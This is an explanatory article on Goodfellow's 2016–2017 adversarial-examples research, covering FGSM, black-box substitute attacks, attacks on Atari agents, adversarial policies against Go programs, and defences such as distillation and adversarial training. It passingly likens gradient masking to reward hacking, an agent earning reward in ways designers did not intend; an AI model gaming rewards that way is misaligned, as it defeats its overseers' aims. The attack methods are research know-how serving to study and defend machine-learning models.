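# Ian Goodfellow's adversarial examples research at OpenAI, 2016–2017

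## What are adversarial examples, and what did Goodfellow do about them at OpenAI?

Ian Goodfellow is an American computer scientist best known for inventing generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other until one of them produces convincing images. He worked at OpenAI, then a small non-profit research laboratory, from March 2016 to the end of February 2017, between two periods at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. Much of his research at OpenAI dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model make mistakes. Adversarial examples are a separate subject from generative adversarial networks, despite the shared word.

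Papernot and Goodfellow's blog post *Breaking things is easy* introduced adversarial examples with a photograph of a panda. An image classifier labels the photograph correctly, but when faint noise is added, it labels the result a gibbon, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The image comes from an older paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Researchers call the added noise the perturbation and write the limit on its size as ε (epsilon). For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

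Goodfellow came to prefer a broader definition than the panda example suggests. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the text of a keynote lecture, he defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small. One of his own examples is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose because it would confuse a vision model. An input counts even if the attack fails, so it makes sense to measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples. Most experiments still use small perturbations because a small enough change leaves the original label correct, and nobody has to label the altered image by hand.

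### Where the idea came from

People were fooling classifiers well before the panda example. The timeline in Goodfellow's October 2016 lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* starts with attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups published the attacks that his own work builds on.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a score for each file and flags it as malicious when the score is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious file and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, up to a fixed distance from the original. The attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF and can only add it, but the detectors were still easy to evade. The paper also covers an attacker who cannot see the detector and so trains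 a surrogate on similar data, an idea that Goodfellow and his co-authors later took much further.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks, where changes too small to see could cause errors. Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, was one of the seven authors. Two of the others, Ilya Sutskever of Google and Wojciech Zaremba of New York University, later co-founded OpenAI. The group used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In one figure, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow says he coined while helping to write it. He considers this discovery and Biggio's concurrent, and acknowledges that Biggio's was published first.

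Szegedy and colleagues also noticed that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled another, which is now called transferability. Handwritten digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled the smaller network. Transfer was far from reliable, with success rates ranging from 2% to 87% across the pairs of models in that experiment.

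### The fast gradient sign method

Searching for each perturbation with an optimiser is slow. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and two colleagues, all then at Google, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method follows from simple algebra on a linear model.

Take a model that multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. An attacker may change every input value by at most ε. Changing xᵢ by an amount ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ. That product can never exceed ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches this limit when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The attacker can set each value independently, so the best perturbation overall is

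η = ε · sign(w)

and the shift in the score is

w·η = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where n is the number of input values and m the average absolute weight. To lower the score the attacker reverses every sign.

Suppose an input has 28,224 values, as many as four greyscale video game frames of 84 by 84 pixels. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1 and an attacker can change each input value by at most ε = 0.001, the attacker can shift the score by 0.001 × 0.1 × 28,224, or about 2.8. In a logistic model, which turns the score into a probability, a fall from 1.4 to −1.4 reduces the probability of a class from about 80% to about 20%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has size 0.1 and coin flips decide the sign of each change, their effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. The attacker's total effect grows with the number of input values,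 which is large for images, even when ε stays the same.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel. It does have a loss J, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction and rate at which each pixel raises that error. Treating the network as if it were linear close to the input x, the same argument yields

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

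where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. One pass of backpropagation, the routine that training already uses to compute gradients, is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since designers pick components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. The main evidence for the linear explanation was that such a crude attack worked. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave one type of network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A plain linear classifier had an even higher error rate, 99.9%, which is evidence against depth as the cause.

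FGSM needs the model's gradient, so the attacker must have the model. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. Researchers use these terms loosely, and in a 2018 lecture Goodfellow asked authors to state exactly how much access they assume. Because of transferability, a black-box attacker can build a separate model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the results on the real target.

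### A hire for other reasons

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI did not recruit Goodfellow for his work on adversarial examples. In *Team++*, the post announcing his arrival, which *Timeline of OpenAI* dates to 31 March 2016, OpenAI praised his generative networks, his earlier maxout network design and his deep learning textbook, but did not mention his security work. It described the laboratory's focus as unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels) and reinforcement learning. Goodfellow still did security research there, much of it with people outside OpenAI.

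### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (July 2016), Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio asked whether tiny perturbations to an image could still fool a neural network that sees the image through a camera. Earlier attacks of this kind had fed the altered pixels straight into the model. A robot or a phone takes its own picture, and the camera might destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Goodfellow's affiliation on the paper was OpenAI, and Kurakin's and Bengio's was Google Brain.

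They deliberately kept the test simple. The target was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and they had full access to it. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photos automatically and ran Inception on them. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen images. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, and ε was at most 16.

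They compared FGSM with two slower attacks. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label the model gives the lowest probability, so a picture of a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. The table gives Inception's accuracy on its first guess at ε = 16. The last column gives the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that stopped working once printed and photographed.

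| Attack | Clean, digital | Altered, digital | Clean, photo | Altered, photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

FGSM images fooled the classifier almost as often after being printed and photographed as they did in digital form. The least-likely class method, which was highly effective on digital images, mostly failed after printing and photography. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks like this one rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. The digital results also qualify the linear explanation. If the network were linear within the range of the perturbation, recomputing the gradient at each step would not make the attack stronger, but it did by a fair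 amount.

An attacker who can choose which picture to display can do better. When the authors kept only images on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence, Inception's accuracy on photographed FGSM images fell to 5.1%. With ε = 2 and random images, FGSM reduced accuracy on photographs only from 65.7% to 54.5%. The 102 images tested are a small sample for measuring a difference of that size.

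The main experiment was white-box. As a black-box demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues pointed a phone running a different classifier at their printouts. It also mislabelled some of them, but they did not measure how often. They photographed everything roughly head-on, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that they had not tested rotation, skew or zoom. That paper presents a method whose adversarial examples, including three-dimensional objects, still fool classifiers under such changes. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that another group had already submitted a paper on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition, though it became public after theirs.

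### Attacking a model through its answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) studied an attacker who can only send inputs to a remote model and read the labels it returns, and who has no large training set.

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Ask the target model to label them, and train a local "substitute" network on the answers.
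3. For each input, use the substitute's gradient to find a direction in which its output is sensitive, take a step that way, and add the new point to the set. This doubles the set.
4. Return to the labelling and training, and repeat for several rounds. Six doublings turn 100 inputs into 6,400.
5. Run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

The first test targeted a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service. The classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.3. The substitute was only 81.2% accurate on ordinary digits, compared with about 95% for the target, but it only had to draw the boundaries between digits in roughly the same places. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google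 misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, in attacks that used a simple logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries.

The attacks were less alarming than the company names suggest, because Papernot and colleagues had trained all three classifiers themselves, by uploading MNIST to the services, and did not attack any product that people relied on. The perturbation was also large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people can still read the digits. The tests do show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the target's design, because the services chose the training method and returned only a finished model.

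The attack also got past defensive distillation, a training technique that flattens the gradient around the training examples. FGSM failed when applied directly to a distilled model but worked when applied through a substitute model, whose gradients were intact. The paper calls this kind of failure gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient attackers use but leaves the model's errors in place.

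It is debatable how much of this work belongs to Goodfellow's year at OpenAI. The paper lists him at OpenAI, but a footnote places the work at Google, and the first version dates from February 2016, before he moved to OpenAI. In May, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow followed it with *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which extended the attack to any type of classifier and reduced the number of queries it needs.

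### A shared toolkit, and other work

Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, a doctoral student at Penn State, also wrote cleverhans, an open-source library of standard attacks hosted under OpenAI's GitHub account. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) explains that the library is named after an early twentieth-century horse whose trainer claimed it could do mathematics. The horse was actually picking up cues from its questioners. A model may resist an attack because it is robust or because the attack is badly written, so researchers need a common implementation to compare results. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018), which used the library to fool networks that identify which camera took a picture, repeats that reasoning.

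The companion blog opened in December 2016 with the post about the panda. Its authors wrote that they knew many ways to attack a model and very few to defend one, and that they hoped for more effective defences within a year. At the time, Goodfellow was working with Kurakin and Bengio on a possible defence, which was to train ImageNet classifiers on adversarial examples.

Two papers from these months concern privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (July 2016) added noise during training to put a mathematical limit on what a network reveals about any one training example. The PATE method (October 2016) trains many "teacher" models on separate portions of sensitive data, then trains a "student" model only on their noisy votes.

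*Team++* had named reinforcement learning as one of two subjects, but little of this work much involved it. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a reward, such as points in a game. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the game-playing agents of the time, the policy was often a neural network that took screen images as input. Such a network has a gradient like any other, so FGSM applies to it with little change. Kurakin and colleagues had listed reinforcement learning agents among the likely next targets. In February 2017, Goodfellow's last month at OpenAI, he and four co-authors published an attack on agents that play Atari games.

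## Can tiny image changes defeat a trained game-playing agent?

Most research on adversarial examples before 2017 dealt with classifiers, and it was unclear whether the results would carry over to agents. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, so two classifiers for the same task learn from similar data. An agent, by contrast, collects its own training data by playing. Its random starting weights and learning algorithm affect which situations it encounters, and therefore what it learns next. So two agents that play a game equally well might respond to different features of the screen. Some algorithms might produce policies that resist attack, and a perturbation made for one agent might not affect another.

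Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested both possibilities on agents that play Atari games. Goodfellow was the third of five authors. The first author, Sandy Huang, was at the University of California, Berkeley, and the last two, Yan Duan and Pieter Abbeel, were at both Berkeley and OpenAI. The attacker changes only the images that reach the trained policy, not the policy itself. These changes ruined the agents' play, and were often too small for an ordinary image file to record.

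### Adapting the fast gradient sign method

To compute the loss that FGSM raises, an attacker normally needs a correct label. A photograph of a panda has one, but nobody labels the right move for each frame of a video game. Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent plays well and used its own top choice as the label. If the policy π gives each action a probability for the input x, and a* is the action with the highest probability, the loss is

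J = −log π(a* | x)

and the perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓJ), as before. Adding it makes the agent less likely to take the action it would otherwise have taken. The attack does not look for the most harmful alternative, and it does not plan ahead.

Two of the three learning algorithms in the study, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), produce policies that output probabilities, so the formula applies directly. The third, DQN (deep Q-network), estimates a Q-value for each action instead of a probability. A Q-value is the total future reward expected after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

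That rule leaves FGSM with almost no usable gradient. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5. The agent takes the first with certainty, and it still does if a small change to the image lowers 2.0 to 1.95. The loss is zero both times, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The three actions now get about 40%, 36% and 24%, and the same small change raises the loss from 0.92 to 0.95, so FGSM has a gradient to use. They used the softmax only to compute perturbations. During play, the DQN agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

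### Three limits on the perturbation

The original FGSM limits how much any single input value can change, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. Huang and colleagues added two versions that limit the perturbation as a whole. One limits its ℓ2 norm, or ordinary geometric length, and the other limits its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. To make the three versions comparable, they set each limit to the size, measured in that norm, of a perturbation that changes every input value by exactly ε.

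The agents' input was the last four screen images, shrunk to a total of 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The square root of 28,224 is 168. At ε = 0.001, the limits are as follows.

| Norm | Limit | How the attack spends it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 for each value | Moves every value by 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | 0.001 × 168 = 0.168 in length | Moves each value in proportion to its gradient |
| ℓ1 | 0.001 × 28,224 ≈ 28 in total | Moves the most influential values as far as they can go |

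A total change of 28 is enough to turn about 28 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong example, the ℓ1 attack adds a false ball below the real one, and the agent misses the real ball and loses the point. A person would notice the second ball. The ℓ∞ attack also makes the agent miss, but with no visible change to the screen.

### What happened to the scores

The study used Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each combination of game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, so the study covers at most 36 policies. All had the same network design, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 256 units. Each reported score is an average over ten games.

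An attacker with full access to the policy could cut the score by half or more in many cases, using an ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.001. Every game and algorithm tested was vulnerable. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

For the same ε, ℓ1 attacks did the most damage. This is not very surprising, because the ℓ1 limit allows every perturbation that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits allow, and more. Perturbations with the same ε can also differ in how easy they are to see, depending on which limit is used.

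The black-box tests checked whether agents differ too much for attacks to transfer between them. In the easier version, the attacker knows the game, the training algorithm and the network design but not the random starting weights, so it trains its own policy and computes perturbations on that. In the harder version, the attacker does not know the algorithm either and uses a policy trained with a different one. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less. But perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered scores significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε, and with the ℓ1 limit they did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack. Agents that gather their own data evidently end up with many of the same weaknesses, at least when they share a game and a network design.

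The ranking of the algorithms is less certain. Some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C, produced only one policy good enough to use. TRPO and A3C each trained for 200 million steps per policy, while the paper reports DQN's training as two days. DQN also ran on different machines and used separately written code. Its weakness could come from any of these differences.

The threat is also narrower than it appears from the scores. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the computer rounds to the nearest level. To use the smallest perturbations, an attacker would have to get inside the agent's software and alter the pixel values on their way from the screen to the network. Huang and colleagues, citing the experiment with printed photographs, suggested that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving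 car, but they did not test such an attack or any defence. They also described no comparison with random noise, so it is impossible to tell from their paper alone how much of the damage came from the direction of the perturbation.

### Noise, timing and attacks during training

Kos and Song (2017), working independently, supplied the missing comparison with random noise in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, submitted to the same conference workshop. They tested only an A3C agent playing Pong. It played well under random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel and badly once the noise reached 0.05. FGSM defeated it with perturbations that they estimated were smaller by an order of magnitude or more.

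They also tested how often an attacker has to act. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame, so the attacker does not need to compute perturbations as fast as the game runs. A third method attacked only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high. It perturbed about 120 frames per game, roughly as many as the first method, but was far more effective. An attack on an image classifier can't be timed this way, because the classifier's images do not form a sequence in which some moments are better to attack than others.

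An attacker can also interfere while the agent is still learning. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, January 2017) described such an attack a few weeks before Huang's paper. The attacker in this case cannot see the target network.

1. Train a separate DQN on the game with the score reversed, so that it learns to lose.
2. Train a copy of the target on the same observations that the target receives.
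3. At each step, look up the move that the losing agent would make next.
4. Use the copy to find a perturbation that makes this move look best, and add it to the next image before the target receives it.

DQN learns partly from its own estimate of the best next move, so a false estimate corrupts what it learns. In Pong, the attacked agent's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there. Behzadan and Munir also tested single game states taken from training. More than 70% of the perturbations made for one network affected a second, so they had already seen adversarial examples transfer between DQNs. Huang and colleagues added tests on whole games played by fully trained agents, on two more algorithms, and of transfer from one algorithm to another.

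### Training agents to resist

Kos and Song tried to defend the agent by continuing its training on perturbed images. The retrained agent withstood FGSM, including at strengths not used in training, and even retraining on random noise helped. They called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. Their maps of which action the agent picks for images near a given one support the warning, because the regions for different actions were at least as fragmented after retraining as before.

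FGSM is also a weak test of such a defence, because changing the agent's chosen action is only a rough substitute for making it lose. Chao Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built an attack that aims to minimise the agent's expected total reward. On Atari games it did more damage than earlier attacks, and training against this kind of worst case produced more robust policies than earlier defences did.

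Researchers now usually state the problem in the form that *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sets out. The game is in a true state s, but an adversary ν replaces it with a perturbed observation s̃, and the policy π chooses its action ã from s̃. The reward r and the next state still depend on the true state. The aim is a policy that keeps

J[ν, π] = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, ãₜ)]

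high even under perturbation, where γ is the discount on later rewards and the sum runs over the whole game.

Choosing how strong the adversary should be during training is difficult. An agent's mistakes accumulate because each one puts it in a worse position, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong attack can make the game unwinnable, leaving the agent with nothing to learn from, while a weak one teaches it little. Other work, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), tries to prove a minimum level of performance. Such a proof also covers attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the assumed limit on the perturbation.

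Research still focuses mainly on altered observations, as it did in 2017. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes this focus and instead studies attackers who interfere with the agent's actions.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

Few real attackers can directly alter the data from an agent's sensors. A pedestrian can affect a car's camera image by choosing how to walk, but not by adding noise to it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an opponent could produce a harmful observation just by moving its body. They used Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example, which does not require a small change.

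The victims were simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo and penalty kicks by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker could watch a victim's actions but had no access to its network. It trained a new opponent by ordinary reinforcement learning, using less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victim. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in positions that caused the runner to make mistakes.

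To check the explanation, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, though it did worse than before against a normal one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the result either. Further training against the adversary protected the runner from it, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the runner, this time by physically getting in the way.

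These robots were not especially good at their games, so it was unclear whether more skilful agents would have the same problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for playing Go. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and it had to win with legal moves. It trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns.

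The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked that trick with a hard-coded rule and ran the attack again. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring before KataGo recognises the danger. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. The ring trick also works on other leading Go programs, and human experts can learn it and win without a computer's help.

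KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

- **Training on hand-picked positions:** The updated KataGo defended well against the original adversary. A retrained version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, and after the developer added examples of that one too, another won 56% against the May 2024 network, even with 65,536 positions searched per move.
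- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence:** After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary most of the time. The last adversary still won 42% of games at the same search depth. A fresh one, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network:** KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, and its developer suspected that this caused the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack.

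Defending against any one known attack was easy. Each defence also made the next attack harder, and the attackers' low win rate at 4,096 positions is real progress. But the attackers always found another version, often with a ring that a human player would barely distinguish from the last. With the network design largely ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does.

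KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. The tests by Tseng and colleagues predate these networks. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool, with messy moves that the program follows until its position collapses. He said this can work even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is weak evidence for such a large claim, but Wang and colleagues had already seen human experts beat superhuman programs with a strategy learned from a bad player.

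## Why did the February 2017 post say that defences fail, and has that held up?

Each defence for the Go programs stopped the attacks its designers knew about but failed against a new one. Goodfellow, Papernot, Huang, Duan, Abbeel and Jack Clark had described the same pattern in classifiers in OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). The post is dated 24 February, but the LessWrong user ike (2017) linked to it under the same title on 17 February, so it was probably online by then. Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote that only two defences, defensive distillation and adversarial training, had a significant effect, and that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both. Most of their reasoning has held up, but their verdict on adversarial training was too harsh.

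### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a classifier in two rounds.

1. Train a network on the usual labels, but divide its final scores by a number T, the "temperature", before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A high T, such as 100, pushes the probabilities closer together.
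2. Run this network on its training images and record the probabilities. A digit might come out as 80% a 7 and 20% a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Put the second network to use without the division.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of one attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped FGSM.

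The protection comes from the last step. During training, the second network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division. If an ordinary network's top two scores differ by 5, the second class has a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to the image measurably changes that probability. After distillation, the gap is about 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the probability is then also zero, so it gives an attack no direction in which to change the image.

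In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner got round this by dividing the scores by T again before computing the gradient. With two other small changes, their attack produced a wrong label of their choice for 96.4% of digits, changing about 36 pixels in each. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, so distillation added no security. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

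Both papers came out at least six months before the OpenAI post, and neither fits its explanation that extra computing power breaks the defence. Carlini and Wagner's first attack needed less computation than the one it replaced, because it could pick pixels one at a time instead of searching through pairs. To break the defence, they had to understand why the old attack had failed.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

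Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the model to label them correctly. Researchers had tried this only on small datasets until Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 classifier on 50 machines and replaced half of the images in each batch with adversarial versions. They made each version by altering the image in a single step towards the label the model considered least likely. They varied the step size, ε, at random up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only perturbations of that size.

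The table gives accuracy on the first guess, with ε = 16 for the altered images. The iterative results come from slightly earlier in training.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step, least-likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training restored most of the accuracy lost to the one-step attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. It did almost nothing against 20-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. This fits well with OpenAI's remark about computing power.

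They did see some protection against black-box attackers, because the attacks that adversarial training failed to stop were the least likely to transfer between models. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% of the images made with the iterative least-likely class method.

A model trained and tested on FGSM images labelled 88.7% of images altered at ε = 8 correctly, but only 76.6% of unaltered images. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. They named this "label leaking" and advised against measuring robustness with one-step methods that use the true label. The effect vanished in their tests when the attack did not use true labels, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified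 Embedding* (2017) reports it even then. The paper's explanation is that after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it. If so, label leaking is partly a symptom of gradient masking.

### Gradient masking

OpenAI explained gradient masking with a thought experiment. A classifier labels a photograph "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". If an attacker changes one pixel slightly, the 0.1% also changes slightly, so the attacker can learn which changes make "cat" more likely. If the owner sets the classifier to output only "airplane", a tiny change to the image doesn't change the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

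But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so the change makes its errors harder to find without removing any. The attacker can still find them by training a substitute model on the classifier's answers and attacking that, because images that fool the substitute often fool the classifier too.

OpenAI argued that adversarial training and distillation both hide gradients by accident. For adversarial training, the evidence was more mixed than the post suggests. Papernot and colleagues had tested it on MNIST in their black-box study. When they trained a network at ε = 0.15, a direct FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time and an attack through a substitute succeeded 39% of the time, as expected if the network was masking its gradients. When they trained at ε = 0.3, the same attacks succeeded 0.9% and 1.3% of the time. They concluded that training against larger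 perturbations was more promising, which the post doesn't mention.

The accusation was right on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) re-examined the adversarially trained Inception model. The model's error rate was 26.6% on one-step adversarial images made using the model itself and 36.3% on images made using a different, undefended network, so an attacker with full access did worse than one without it. Taking a random step of half the permitted size before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%, although this attack, like FGSM, computes only one gradient.

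Tramèr and colleagues explained that a network can achieve a low loss on adversarial examples either by becoming robust or by causing the attack to produce weak examples. Images made on the network they studied were less effective even against undefended networks, which showed that it was causing the attack to produce weak examples. They compared this failure to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

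To fix this, they took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot affect. For a larger Inception model, this lowered the error rate under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on ordinary images. The model came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, but white-box iterative attacks still broke it.

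### Three obstacles to a better defence

OpenAI gave three reasons to expect further failures, the first of which was a lack of theory. An adversarial example is the solution to an optimisation problem, such as finding the permitted change to an input that raises the loss most. For a neural network this problem is non-linear and non-convex, so it can have many separate peaks, and nobody had the mathematics to show that a defence had removed them all.

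A model also has to produce good outputs for every possible input, though in ordinary use it receives only a tiny fraction of them. Finally, the defences were not adaptive. Each might block one kind of attack, but it left another vulnerability open to an attacker who knew about the defence.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made progress on the first problem four months later. They wrote the aim of adversarial training as

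min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and no value in the perturbation δ may exceed ε in size. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the designer's. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, in one step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the limit, takes many small steps and pulls back any pixel that strays outside.

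They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. This suggests, but does not prove, that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD.

Networks trained on PGD examples held up far better than OpenAI's post suggested. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, one network labelled 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 93.2% under a 40-step attack. An attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which took about 50 times as much computing, lowered accuracy under attack only to 89.3%. CIFAR-10 was harder. At ε = 8 out of 255, accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary photographs and 45.8% under attack, so the network still mislabelled more than half the attacked images. Network size also mattered, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected. Small networks trained this way gave every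 image the same label.

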